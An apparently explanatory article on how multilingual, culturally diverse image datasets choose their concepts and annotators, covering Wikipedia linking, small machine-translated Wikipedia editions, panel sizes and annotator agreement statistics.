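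Human annotators who checked the test portion accepted 98.25% of the matches between concept and region. This is good evidence that the list has few outright errors, but not that it represents each country well. There were only ten annotators, so they can't have been natives of most of the places they judged, and they relied partly on web searches. They also saw only what GPT-4o had let through, and missing entries are much harder to spot than wrong ones.

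Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, compared several methods in a project covering 29 countries. They started with Wikidata, where landmarks and historical events far outnumbered everything else. They then asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ten times for 30 new items per country and category, excluding the items they already had each time, which gave up to 300 candidates for a category such as German clothing. They ranked the candidates by web search popularity and sent only the least popular 30% to three native annotators, assuming that obscure items were the most likely to be invented.

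An item passed if any one of the three annotators accepted it. This rule keeps regional items that the other two might not know, which MaRVL's vote would tend to exclude, but it also lets errors through. If each annotator independently accepts a false item one time in ten, at least one of the three will accept it 27% of the time. Stepanyan and colleagues don't report how many items the annotators rejected, and they acknowledge that the more popular 70% may contain unchecked mistakes.

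The team then asked people in nine of the countries to name foods, clothing and festivals. This added about 200 items per category that the earlier steps, including the model's ten rounds, had missed. Doing this in all 29 countries was too expensive, so the team saved it for subjects that vary by region and have little written about them. That seems the right use of a limited budget.

The same gap appeared in work on India. For *DIWALI*, a list of cultural items for adapting texts, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) first prompted GPT-4o and found that its suggestions came from Wikipedia and covered the country's diversity poorly. They added searches of official cultural and tourism websites and ended up with 8,817 items from 36 states and territories, in 17 categories they had brainstormed. One author inspected every item, which was worthwhile because an earlier, automatically extracted list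 had classed "Light", "Africa" and "Nepal" as Indian rituals. But tourism offices write for visitors, which may explain why dance forms are the second-largest category, with 1,105 entries.

Using a different model may not help much. Van Liemt and colleagues asked three models to describe the nine cultures in their survey and compared the results with people's answers. The models' errors were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.97, and the researchers liken this shared outlook to a tourist's gaze. But the correlation overstates how much bias the models share, because of how the answers were scored. The models' long answers were credited with every category they mentioned, while people's short answers mentioned only a few. All three models therefore spread their mentions fairly evenly across the categories, and subtracting the same human figures from three even spreads is bound to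 give similar errors. The study shows that models don't rank the parts of a culture as residents do, but it is weaker evidence that they share a hidden bias.

A longer list of concepts can also do harm. *CONCAP* (2025) describes a captioning system that looks up relevant concepts before it writes. Adding a list of cultural terms made its captions worse in many languages, apparently because the list brought in irrelevant terms. On a small set of pictures, concepts chosen by a native Arabic speaker raised the caption score from 13.9 to 17.9. The comparison favours the speaker, who had also picked the pictures and could see them while choosing the concepts. Still, it suggests that a few well-chosen concepts can help more than thousands of loosely relevant ones.

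### Everyday or emblematic

Whatever method they use, dataset makers have to choose between everyday things and things that represent a culture. MaRVL's instructions favoured everyday things, but many later projects favour culturally distinctive ones. Liu, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o keep only concepts that were "unique and very famous" within a country and uncommon elsewhere, a rule that admitted Peking duck but not duck. *Camellia* (2025), a text benchmark for Asian languages, has annotators exclude generic foods such as bread and butter. For *Beyond Words* (2025), researchers reused most of CVQA's categories and chose pictures with strong cultural cues.

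Emblems are convenient. A question about Peking duck has one correct answer, and there is little doubt which country it belongs to. But a filter for uniqueness would have removed "bridegroom", the concept that exposed ImageNet's failure in Hyderabad, because every country has bridegrooms. The same goes for basketball, which MaRVL's speakers chose in all five languages, and whose pictures differ in the players and the courts. Shared concepts like these show whether a model recognises the local form of a familiar thing, and a list of emblems can't test that. (GlobalRG, a 2024 benchmark, has a task devoted to such cultural universals.)

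Emblems also risk stereotyping a culture, even when natives suggest them. One French participant in the survey by van Liemt and colleagues answered "baguette, the beret, and snails". Others named things that aren't national emblems, such as accents or, in Brazil, family, education and financial difficulty. Van Liemt and colleagues asked what people considered important in their culture, which encourages them to describe it as they would to a stranger. Asking what they had seen that week would probably produce fewer stereotypes.

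A list of common things carries a different risk because it usually reflects what the majority does. A minority's staple food will be outvoted in every round, and the finished dataset will then present the majority's food as the national cuisine. AlKhamissi and colleagues make a related criticism of text benchmarks whose makers treat the most frequent judgment as correct and disagreement as noise, and they would rather record the disagreement. This is easy to do for a concept list by keeping the items that received a single vote and noting who proposed them and where those people live.

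Yadav and colleagues go further and object to treating culture as a set of things to name. Their example is a CVQA picture of a rice cake, about which one could also ask who usually prepares it, whether people make it at home or buy it in the street, and whether it has a religious meaning. Such questions would help with both kinds of concept. A beret, for example, is a stereotype mainly when the dataset has no information about who wears one and how often.

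The makers of a new dataset can ask the same speakers separately what they commonly see and what they feel represents them, then label each concept by the question it answers. Some concepts will have both labels, as jallikattu, a Tamil bull-taming sport, might. Reporting a model's results separately for each label would show whether it recognizes a country's famous dishes but fails on an ordinary kitchen.

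## Linking concepts to Wikipedia and what that leaves out

Words alone don't always identify a concept. One of the concepts Chinese speakers chose for MaRVL translates literally as "mandarin duck pot", but it is a divided hot-pot vessel that holds two broths. Geigle and colleagues also point out that ImageNet's class "walking stick" refers to an insect, but a translator who saw only the label would probably choose the word for a cane. Many dataset makers avoid such mistakes by linking each concept to a Wikipedia page.

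### From a name to a page

Liu and colleagues give the guzheng, a Chinese zither, as an example of what a speaker might name under musical instruments. A link to its page can help at several stages:

1. A speaker pastes the address of the guzheng's page in the Chinese edition, which settles which instrument they mean.
2. One speaker may write the name in traditional characters and another in simplified ones, but both reach the same page, so the researchers can add up their votes.
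3. The page has links to articles on the guzheng in other editions, so a researcher who reads no Chinese can look it up in English.
4. The researchers count those editions as a rough measure of how widely known the instrument is.
5. People who later collect photographs can check the page to avoid confusing the guzheng with the Japanese koto.

A definition written for the dataset could do most of what a Wikipedia link does, but someone would have to write and translate it, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers have already done that work for free.

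### Concepts without a page

MaRVL's speakers wrote down only a concept's name in the rare cases where they couldn't find a Wikipedia page for it. Yet Liu and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that "all our concepts are mapped to Wikipedia pages".

Both statements can be true if the concepts without a page all lost the vote, or if the researchers later found pages for them. Taken literally, the second statement means that no concept without a page reached the final list, so the fallback made no difference to the dataset.

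The rarity of missing pages is also weak evidence that Wikipedia covers these cultures well. Speakers were paid for links, so one who thought of two dishes had a reason to submit the one with a page. Nobody counted the dishes that speakers thought of but left out. A name without a link was also harder to match with other speakers' answers, because spellings of dialect words and names from unwritten traditions vary.

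A concept can also be matched to the wrong thing. MaRVL's English translation of the Swahili concept *leso* is "handkerchief", but one of the statements about it describes several people wearing a *leso*. In Kenya, *leso* also means the kanga, a printed cotton cloth wrapped around the body, which would fit the statement better. A team that linked *leso* to the English page on handkerchiefs would record it as an object known almost everywhere, when it may be a garment typical of East Africa.

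### Counting language editions

After linking each concept to a Wikipedia page, researchers can count the language editions that cover it. Liu and colleagues did this and found that most ImageNet concepts have pages in 30 or fewer editions. They matched synsets to pages by hand because automatic matching is unreliable.

The count depends partly on how many people know a concept, but also on who edits Wikipedia and what they like to write about. Some editions also consist largely of articles generated by software. For example, a program called Lsjbot generated most of the articles in the Cebuano edition, many of them on plant and animal species.

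To show how far the count can be wrong, the following invented example compares a street game that children play in much of Africa with a deep-sea snail that only specialists know.

| | Street game | Deep-sea snail |
|---|---|---|
| Language communities where most people know it | 25 | 0 |
| Editions with a page | 1 | 60 |
| Pages generated by software | 0 | 50 |
| Monthly readers per page | 30,000 | 20 |
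| Monthly readers in total | 30,000 | 1,200 |

Measured by the number of Wikipedia editions that cover it, the snail is sixty times as universal as the game, and still ten times as universal if the pages written by software are removed. Giving more weight to languages with many speakers probably wouldn't help either, since the snail's sixty languages are likely to have more speakers combined than the game's one.

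The game ranks first by number of readers. Wikipedia publishes readership figures for its pages, so a research team could easily make this check. But the figures leave out people who are offline and people whose language has no page on the concept. For a concept that matters to the dataset, asking a few speakers of each language whether they know it would be more reliable than any of these counts.

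Liu and colleagues also applied their measure to MaRVL and found that its concepts have pages in more Wikipedia editions than ImageNet's, even though speakers chose them to represent particular languages. The researchers suggest that MaRVL's concepts are more typical of their categories, and so are shared with neighbouring cultures.

A simpler explanation is that many of MaRVL's concepts, such as the drum, the mask and the avocado, are more general than ImageNet's, which include scores of dog breeds. A page on drums will exist in far more Wikipedia editions than a page on the Blenheim spaniel, whichever culture chose the concept. Requiring a Wikipedia page also favoured well-documented subjects. A fairer comparison would match concepts of similar specificity, such as jallikattu with an equally specialised sport from ImageNet.

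Liu and colleagues counted language families and large regions as well as Wikipedia editions. Counting families is better because pages in Danish, Norwegian and Swedish then count once instead of three times. The languages with pages on ImageNet's concepts come mostly from Europe and Asia. Some of that skew comes from Wikipedia, which has larger editions in those languages. But MaRVL's concepts have Wikipedia pages in languages from more families and regions, so the choice of concepts must also matter.

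### Class names in a hundred languages

Babel-ImageNet, the dataset by Geigle and colleagues, relies on Wikipedia indirectly. It takes its class names from BabelNet, a dictionary network that merges 53 sources, including Wikipedia, Wikidata and WordNets in dozens of languages. BabelNet and ImageNet both use the identifiers of the English WordNet, so a program can go from an ImageNet class to its BabelNet entry and collect the words listed there in every language, without confusing the two meanings of a name like "walking stick", which can be an insect or a cane.

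The team then discarded any word that also appeared among the English names for the class, because a model could recognise it from its English training. They also discarded words that BabelNet had obtained by machine translation. For each language, they kept the first remaining word, and if no words remained, they left the class out for that language.

The results for MaRVL's five languages and two others show how much the lists vary:

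| Language | ImageNet classes with a name (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Finnish | 973 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 885 |
| Turkish | 559 |
| Indonesian | 463 |
| Tamil | 346 |
| Swahili | 220 |
| Oromo | 18 |

Finnish has about five million speakers, while Oromo has tens of millions, mostly in Ethiopia. The length of a language's list therefore tracks its coverage in dictionaries and encyclopedias much more closely than its number of speakers. Across the 100 languages, list length had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the amount of text in each language in a large web collection.

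Some of the variation comes from the clean-up. The team removed words that match English, so Italian would have no name for pizza unless BabelNet lists another Italian word for it. This may be one reason German (738 names) and French (799) have fewer names than Finnish. The rule makes sense for testing whether a model understands a language, but a language can have a word for a concept even if the dataset has no name for it.

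The names that remain are mostly correct. Geigle and colleagues checked names in seven languages, with native speakers for four and online dictionaries for the three with the shortest lists. They found errors in 5.4% of names on average.

Shorter lists of classes make the test easier for a model, so the team repeated it with random sets of 100 classes per language, using the full list where a language had fewer. mSigLIP's average accuracy rose from 57% to 76% in the high-resource languages but stayed at 17% in the very-low-resource languages, which widened the gap from 39 points to more than 58. Anyone who compares the uncorrected scores will therefore underestimate how much worse the model does in the very-low-resource languages.

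Geigle and colleagues also warn that the benchmark may overestimate how useful a model is in some cultures, because all its classes come from ImageNet. Giving these classes Tamil names doesn't add the many Tamil concepts that WordNet lacks, so a model could name all 346 Tamil classes correctly and still fail to recognise jallikattu.

Within those limits, Babel-ImageNet seems to give a reasonable estimate of how well a model handles a language. Models that did well on it in a given language also tended to do well at finding the right photograph for a caption that a native speaker wrote for XM3600, with a correlation of 0.75. Babel-ImageNet can't measure how well a model covers the places where people speak the language.

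### Building a dataset from Wikipedia's captions

In *Concept-pedia*, Ghonim, Bejgu and colleagues (2025) took their concepts from Wikipedia instead of matching an existing list to it. They started with 4.6 million picture captions in the English edition. Editors often link words in a caption to other pages, and each link shows what the picture probably depicts.

Only 1.1 million captions originally had links, so the team added more. If a caption mentions "cathedrals" without a link, and the article links "cathedral" elsewhere, the software copies that link to the caption. It also matches synonyms and redirects, which are alternative titles that lead to the same page. This tripled the number of captions with at least one link.

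About 85% of the linked entries were named things rather than concepts. The team replaced each one with its type, so the Colosseum became an amphitheatre. Finally, they kept merging concepts with fewer than five pictures into more general ones until every concept had at least five.

| Stage | Captions with a link | Concepts | Concepts with at least five pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' own links | 1.1 million | 114,000 | 46,000 |
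| After adding links | 3.4 million | 165,000 | 48,000 |
| After merging | 3.4 million | 101,000 | 101,000 |

The dataset's headline figure of 165,000 concepts is from before merging, when most concepts had too few pictures to be useful for training. After merging, it has about 101,000 concepts with enough pictures for each, still more than four times as many concepts as ImageNet.

The merging step keeps a concept separate only if English Wikipedia has enough images of it. If there were only three captioned photographs of a regional dumpling, for example, they would be placed under "dumpling" or "food". Local concepts are the most likely to be lost this way because fewer people write about them in English. Ghonim and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the English edition may introduce cultural bias, and they hope to add other languages.

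The automatic links are fairly accurate. In samples of 200, people judged all the editors' own links and exact matches correct, along with 96% of the synonym matches and 84% of the redirects. Redirects are less accurate because they can lead to a related subject, as when "driver" leads to the page on driving. The dataset records how each link was made, so users can leave out the less reliable ones.

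### How far models depend on ImageNet's concepts

Ghonim and colleagues also made a smaller test set, Concept-10k, to find out whether models that do well on ImageNet recognise other things. It has 49,185 pictures of 9,837 concepts, and two linguists checked each picture. Its concepts fall into 28 broad categories, including events and feelings, while the 1,000 concepts in the ImageNet contest cover only 11.

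The best model Ghonim and colleagues tested, a version of SigLIP (a close relative of CLIP), correctly identified 83.2% of the ImageNet pictures but only 40.3% of those in Concept-10k. They attribute the gap mainly to Concept-10k's wider range of concepts and see it as evidence of a bias towards ImageNet.

To check whether the pictures caused the drop, they collected Wikipedia pictures of ImageNet's own 1,000 concepts. A slightly smaller SigLIP model scored 83.0% on these and 87.6% on a matching sample from ImageNet, so the new pictures account for only a small part of the drop.

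That check does not account for the number of labels a model chooses among, which is 1,000 on ImageNet and nearly 10,000 on Concept-10k. Geigle and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet falls steadily as the number of labels grows, even when the concepts are of the same kind. Some of the 43-point drop would therefore occur with any list of this size. Testing the models on random sets of 1,000 concepts from Concept-10k would show how much of the drop comes from the longer list.

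Comparing categories within Concept-10k avoids this problem, because the model chooses from the same labels every time. The table gives the accuracy of the best SigLIP model before and after extra training on Concept-pedia.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 69.2% | 71.9% |
| Food | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| Plants | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Artefacts | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| Events | 33.4% | 36.1% |
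| Law | 19.2% | 23.1% |

The low scores for events and law are easy to explain, because legal concepts are hard to photograph. The artefact score is more informative because ImageNet is heavily weighted towards artefacts. A model that had only learned the subjects most common in ImageNet should do well on them, yet the model scored 28 points lower on artefacts than on animals. Training on a category evidently doesn't prepare a model to recognise everything in it, and learning to recognise toasters may not help with an unfamiliar farm tool.

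Extra training on Concept-pedia raised overall accuracy by about five points on average and barely changed ImageNet scores. This suggests that the models lacked examples of many concepts and could learn them without forgetting much else. But the training and test pictures both come from English Wikipedia, so some of the gain may be due to the models adapting to that source.

The results are good evidence that a high ImageNet score is a poor guide to accuracy on a wider vocabulary. They are weaker evidence about culture, because Concept-10k covers more subjects but adds no new languages or groups of editors.

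The test set also repeats one of ImageNet's faults by leaving out the basic-level words that people use most and keeping more specific ones. To simplify scoring and avoid having two correct answers for a picture, the team removed any concept that included another one on the list. If "race car" was on the list, they dropped "car".

### What the smaller editions contain

Adding more editions would help only if their pages were good. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, Wikipedia has editions in over 340 languages, and volunteers are developing and testing about 400 more. The existing editions cover only about one in twenty of the world's languages, and many are tiny. Around 2023, the English edition had more than 6.6 million articles, while the Greenlandic edition had about 240, less than three times the number of concepts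 MaRVL has for each language.

Much of the text in small Wikipedia editions comes from machine translation. Volunteers who work on four African languages told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also examined the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences had some machine-translated text. Both estimates are rough, and the Inuktitut one includes pages that people may have partly written. Machine translation can be useful when a fluent speaker corrects it, but small editions have few fluent speakers to do so.

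The Greenlandic edition closed partly for this reason. On 12 September 2025, a member of Wikimedia's language committee accepted the proposal to close it (Meta-Wiki, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, 2025). About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two of them had contributed over two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Translation software had often produced nonsense, which the one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete. The committee member judged that the site could harm the language and ordered any remaining content moved to the Incubator, where volunteers develop new editions.

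Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes how Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the Greenlandic Wikipedia, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to people who couldn't read it. It also describes a possible feedback loop. Wikipedia can be one of the largest collections of online text in a small language, so AI developers train translation systems on it. Bad translations on Wikipedia then become training data, and the next system produces more of them. This is plausible, but the Greenlandic case doesn't show how much any later system learned from these pages.

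The more immediate problem for dataset makers is that a bad page passes the same checks as a good one. It still adds to the count of Wikipedia editions that cover the concept, and its title may be a word that no speaker uses. Babel-ImageNet's clean-up removes words that BabelNet labels as machine translations, but it may miss a machine-translated title that someone pasted into Wikipedia, because BabelNet could list that title as coming from an ordinary article.

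Machine translation also affects which subjects a Wikipedia edition covers. Someone who translates a hundred English articles for a small edition adds subjects that English-speaking editors chose. The edition grows, and ImageNet's concepts look more universal, but the new articles add nothing about local life. A dataset maker who sees only the number of articles might mistake this growth for better coverage of the culture.

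Wikipedia's editions share a library of photographs, so a translated article on weddings can easily show the same bride and groom as the original. MaRVL avoided this by having native speakers choose its photographs separately. Concept-pedia took all its pictures from the English edition, and extending it to other editions would require checking how many new pictures each one adds.

### Keeping concepts that have no page

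Dataset makers can avoid relying on Wikipedia by asking contributors to define concepts themselves. A contributor would write the concept's local name, explain it in a sentence or two and attach a photograph. At MaRVL's rate for captions, definitions for 90 concepts would cost £54 per language before translation.

Local definitions make it harder to find the concepts that languages share. A program can match concepts linked to Wikipedia immediately, but without those links someone has to decide whether a Tamil drum and a Swahili drum are the same concept. A dataset the size of MaRVL, with five languages and five concepts per language in each of 18 fields, would need 25 comparisons per field for each pair of languages, or about 4,500 across all ten pairs. Most would take seconds, but the number of language pairs grows quickly, and thirty languages would require nearly 196,000 comparisons.

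A cultural association, school or museum could also supply a complete list of its own. This would let people include things that nobody has written about, and group them as they see fit. But one community might list eleven kinds of dumpling and another just "dumpling", and their headings might not correspond. Researchers could still test models on each list, but they couldn't fairly compare communities by number of concepts or by model scores.

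Much less is lost if links are optional. Contributors would define every concept and add a Wikipedia link where a suitable page exists. If 90% of concepts had links, only about 19% of the pairs would include a concept without one, reducing the 4,500 comparisons to about 860. Contributors could also note whether the page covers the same thing, something broader or something narrower. A Swahili speaker could then point out that the page on handkerchiefs doesn't describe a worn *leso*.

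Researchers may then compare languages using only the linked concepts, because that is easier. This would bring back the original bias, since Wikipedia's editors already cover those concepts. The dataset's makers can guard against this by publishing, for each language, the share of concepts without a Wikipedia page and reporting models' scores on those concepts separately.

Contributors also need the same pay for a concept with no page as for one with a link. Otherwise they will have the same incentive as MaRVL's speakers to leave out concepts without pages. Someone who speaks the language should group different spellings of a name before counting the votes, so that a concept known only by word of mouth has a fair chance of being kept.

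Concepts without a Wikipedia page will still be at a disadvantage later. Automatic tools that look up pictures in a knowledge base won't find these concepts, and developers who filter training data with word lists from Wikipedia may discard texts that mention them. Someone could at least use a published definition to write the missing page.

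## Recruiting annotators and judging how many are enough

Annotators are the people who choose a dataset's concepts and pictures, write its texts or check its labels. A multilingual image dataset often has fewer than a dozen annotators for each language or country, so how it represents a culture depends heavily on who they are and how the dataset's makers recruited them.

### Who the annotators are

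Liu and colleagues hired different people for each stage of MaRVL. For each language, five speakers listed concepts, two collected pictures and two to four wrote the statements. The writers were professional translators with at least a bachelor's degree.

For CVQA, Romero and colleagues recruited linguists and language-technology researchers from their own network. They offered co-authorship to anyone who contributed at least 100 validated questions or managed several country-language pairs. A pair needed only 200 questions, so two people could have written all of them.

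Five of the BanglaVerse paper's nine authors did the annotation themselves. Sayeedi and colleagues describe four as senior undergraduates in data science and the fifth as a researcher who settled disagreements. For CultureVLM, Liu, Jin and colleagues hired ten people through a contractor to check material on 188 countries. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in text rather than images, used 44 native speakers to cover four countries.

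| Dataset | Annotators | Found through | What the makers report about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRVL | Per language: 5 for concepts, 2 for pictures, 2 to 4 for statements | Two online job platforms | Where they mostly lived |
| CVQA | At least 2 per country-language pair | Research networks | About 89% had lived in the country for over 16 years; most were aged 18 to 30; about a third were women |
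| BanglaVerse | 5 in all | The research team | Native Bengali speakers, four of them undergraduates |
| CultureVLM | 10 in all | A contractor | Aged 20 to 36, all with degrees |
| *JuICE* | 10 to 14 per country | Universities and a job platform | Had spent at least half their lives in the country |

CVQA, BanglaVerse and CultureVLM all relied mainly on young annotators, who in at least the last two were mostly students or graduates. Such annotators may know current television stars but not how their grandparents cooked or farmed.

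CultureVLM's pool of ten annotators is the smallest relative to its task. Two annotators judged each item and a third verified it. If each annotator knew one country as a native, natives could have made all three judgements for at most three countries. The annotators' web searches may often have led them back to the Wikipedia articles the concepts came from, or to pages based on those articles.

### Job platforms and emigrants

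Liu and colleagues recruited workers for MaRVL through Prolific, where people take part in paid research, and Proz, where translators find clients. The Prolific workers lived mostly in North America and Western Europe, while nearly all the Proz workers lived in Indonesia, India, Turkey, China, Tanzania, Kenya or Somalia.

People from both platforms chose concepts and pictures, but only Proz workers wrote the statements. Emigrants may therefore have had more influence over what MaRVL depicts than over how its sentences read. The reverse would be better for a dataset about culture, since a fluent speaker living anywhere can write a statement about how many players are wearing yellow shirts.

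MaRVL's annotators were asked for things commonly seen among speakers of the language, but someone who emigrated fifteen years ago may answer from memory or from festivals abroad. Location also affects search results, so a Swahili speaker in London who searches for a wedding may see different photographs from one in Dar es Salaam. Emigrants still belong to the language community, and a dataset of Tamil speakers' lives could reasonably include those in Toronto. Counting the votes separately by country of residence would show whether emigrants chose different concepts.

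The pay may also have influenced what workers submitted. Liu and colleagues report paying £15 to £20 an hour. At £0.10 a link, a worker had to submit one every 24 seconds to earn £15 an hour, which favours whatever comes to mind first. That may help in finding familiar concepts, but it leaves little time to think of others.

A residence rule can exclude people with little experience of a country, but it is imprecise. Under the half-of-life rule in *JuICE*, a 60-year-old who emigrated at 30 qualifies after three decades away, while a 40-year-old who arrived at 21 and never left does not. Recording annotators' years of residence lets later users apply the rule that suits their purpose.

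### What a panel of five can miss

Some concepts miss MaRVL's two-vote threshold purely by luck. Suppose that a share p of all speakers would name a certain dish, and that the five panel members are a random sample of speakers. The chance that none of them names it is (1 − p)⁵. The chance that exactly one does is 5p(1 − p)⁴, since any of the five could be that person. The chance of at least two votes is whatever remains:

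1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

For a dish that one speaker in five would name, this gives 1 − 0.328 − 0.410 = 0.262, or about 26%. The table compares a panel of five with a panel of 20 under two thresholds.

| Share of speakers who would name the concept | At least 2 votes from 5 | At least 8 votes from 20 | At least 2 votes from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | Under 0.1% | 61% |
| 20% | 26% | 3% | 93% |
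| 30% | 47% | 23% | 99% |
| 50% | 81% | 87% | Almost 100% |

With MaRVL's panel, a concept that half of all speakers would name has almost a one in five chance of being left off the list. The true chance is higher because MaRVL also caps the number of concepts per field, so a dish with two votes is dropped if five others have three each.

Liu and colleagues say they chose five people because that was generally enough for high agreement on concepts. But agreement is a poor test of whether a panel is large enough, since five students from one city might agree almost perfectly. A better test is to recruit a second panel of five and compare the two lists. A concept that 30% of speakers would name has only a 47% chance of getting enough votes from the second panel, even if the first panel kept it. If the lists differ a lot, the panel needs more people.

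Adding people does not necessarily help minorities, however. If a concept needs votes from 40% of annotators, it needs two votes from a panel of five and eight from a panel of 20. A concept that 20% of speakers would name meets that threshold 26% of the time with five annotators, but only 3% of the time with 20. The larger panel measures the concept's popularity more accurately, so it more reliably rejects a concept whose popularity is below the threshold.

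Recruiting 20 people while keeping the threshold at two votes would save most such concepts, but it would also admit more idiosyncratic ones. A concept that only 2% of speakers would name passes about 6% of the time, and a language has many of these. A second round of judging would have to remove the ones that pass.

### Recruiting from each group separately

Stratified recruitment means deciding in advance how many people to recruit from each group. It helps minorities most when each group also has its own vote.

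Suppose a community makes up a fifth of a language's speakers. If 60% of people in the community would name a certain porridge and nobody outside it would, then 12% of all speakers would name it.

| Method | Chance that the porridge gets enough votes |
|---|---|
| 20 people at random, 8 votes needed | 0.1% |
| 10 people from the community and 10 others, 8 votes needed overall | 17% |
| 10 people from the community and 10 others, 4 votes needed within either group | 95% |

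In the second method, eight of the community's ten members have to name the porridge, because nobody outside the community names it. The third method applies the same 40% threshold to each group separately.

The porridge can still be left out if both groups compete for the same five slots per field. Each group therefore needs a quota of concepts too, for example three for the majority and two for the community. Or each group could fill five slots of its own, which would require up to twice as many pictures and texts.

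Giving a small group extra places distorts an overall score, but researchers can correct this by weighting each group by its share of the population. Suppose a model scores 60% on the majority's concepts and 40% on those of a community that makes up a fifth of the population. The simple average is 50%, and the weighted average is 56%. Researchers should report both groups' scores beside the average, since neither average shows the 20-point gap.

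The number of groups grows quickly. Four regions, three age bands and two religions make 24 combinations, and ten people for each would mean 240 per language. At MaRVL's rates, a complete list cost at most £18 per person, so 240 lists would cost up to £4,320 before platform fees. Few projects can find that many people, so most will have to choose one or two divisions, and local people are the best judges of which ones matter.

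### What agreement between annotators measures

Dataset papers often report inter-annotator agreement as evidence of quality. Two people who guess will sometimes agree by accident, so researchers usually correct for chance with a statistic called kappa. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

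Suppose two annotators label 100 statements as true or false. Each calls 50 of them true, and they agree on 90. If they had guessed at those rates, they would have agreed on half. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If each annotator calls 95 of the 100 statements true and they again agree on 90, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. Kappa is then slightly below zero, because the annotators never both call the same statement false.

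For MaRVL, Liu and colleagues asked two new people to label 200 finished examples per language. They measured agreement among these labels and the writer's own with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators that corrects for chance agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.887 for Swahili to 0.966 for Tamil. MaRVL's true and false labels are evenly balanced by design, so even the Swahili figure means that pairs of annotators agreed about 94% of the time.

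These are excellent results, but they measure only whether people can tell if a statement fits a pair of photographs. The results are partly due to an earlier round of checking, in which other validators flagged disputed labels and the writers revised them.

The kappas don't measure whether the concepts or pictures are representative. Three Tamil speakers could agree just as well on how many red buses appear in a photograph of London. Five people chose the concepts and two chose the pictures before anyone measured agreement, and neither choice affects kappa as long as the statements are clear.

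Similar backgrounds can raise agreement too. BanglaVerse reports a kappa of 0.87 among its five authors. Several of their disputes were about how much cultural detail to include or how to interpret a subtle cultural element in a picture, and the fifth author settled these. Annotators from different districts and occupations might have disagreed more often, which would have lowered kappa but given the dataset a wider view of Bengali life.

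### When disagreement is an error

If two annotators count different numbers of players in the same photograph, at least one is probably wrong, but both may be right if they disagree about whether a meal looks festive. ImageNet's voting rule treated both kinds of disagreement the same way, so it could have removed a photograph of a bridegroom who looked unfamiliar to the annotators.

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 626 pictures for studying the second kind of disagreement. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable. Half the pictures show American subjects and half show Chinese ones, in food, fashion and architecture. Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators, all fluent in both cultures, answered an evaluative question about each picture on a scale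 from 1 to 5.

Annotators within each group agreed well with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that also works for rating scales, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese annotators. But the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12, so one group's opinion of a picture barely helped predict the other's. Their ratings differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 for Chinese food.

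A real difference in judgement between the two groups best explains the gap. Both groups gave nearly the same answers when asked how American or Chinese each picture was, so the gap doesn't come from misunderstanding the pictures. Random carelessness doesn't explain it either, because it would have lowered agreement within the groups.

The size of this difference is weak evidence about ordinary images, however, because Lee and colleagues deliberately chose many items that would divide the groups, and an AI system generated all the pictures. A repeat with 30 pairs of real photographs found the same pattern, but weaker. Five people also can't represent the United States or China, even if they agree with each other. Lee and colleagues expect that people who knew only one of the cultures would have differed more. If so, emigrants may be a poor substitute for residents when a dataset depends on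 judgements like these.

Combining annotators' answers can hide differences between groups. If five people from one group rate a meal 2 and five from another rate it 4, the average is 3, which nobody chose. A majority vote is no better, because the larger group decides which answer counts as correct. Keeping both groups' ratings avoids the problem, but the dataset maker must know which group each annotator belongs to.

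*JuICE* takes a stricter approach. Two native speakers mark and explain the errors in each text, and an error stays in the dataset only if every human who judges it agrees. In one story, for example, jasmine is a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. The agreement rule gives users confidence in the errors that remain, but it would remove the jasmine error and its explanation if a second reader came from a place without that association. Dataset makers could keep such cases in a separate file and ask more people from each region about them.

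### Whether a few people can represent a group

AlKhamissi and colleagues criticize many of the text benchmarks they reviewed for assuming that a few annotators can speak for a group's norms, which hides differences of class, gender, generation and religion. They also argue that an annotator's choices reflect that person's own relationship with a tradition, and that work and institutions shape the answers. On this view, measuring agreement between annotators only partly solves the problem, and using language models instead of people as cultural judges makes it worse.

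Their review leaves out image datasets, but the objection applies to them too. Dataset makers had given practical reasons for small pools before this critique appeared. Liu and colleagues chose the platforms that covered the most languages and still struggled to find qualified writers. Liu, Jin and colleagues argue that hiring experts from many countries and ethnic groups is expensive and hard to scale.

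Scarcity is a good explanation for the small number of caption writers in MaRVL, who had to be professional translators on a particular website. It is less convincing for the concept lists, since tens of millions of people speak Tamil and any of them can name ten drinks. Listing concepts is the step that most needs a wide range of people, and it is also one of the cheapest. Twenty listers would have cost at most £360 per language before fees, compared with £90 for five.

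Using local judges to check CultureVLM's test set would add less cost than it first appears. The set has 11,085 concepts, or about 59 per country. Three local judges for each country would make 564 people, each checking about 59 concepts, and the total number of judgements would be the same as with ten people. The extra expense would come from finding, instructing and paying 564 people, which is a real obstacle but mostly an organisational one.

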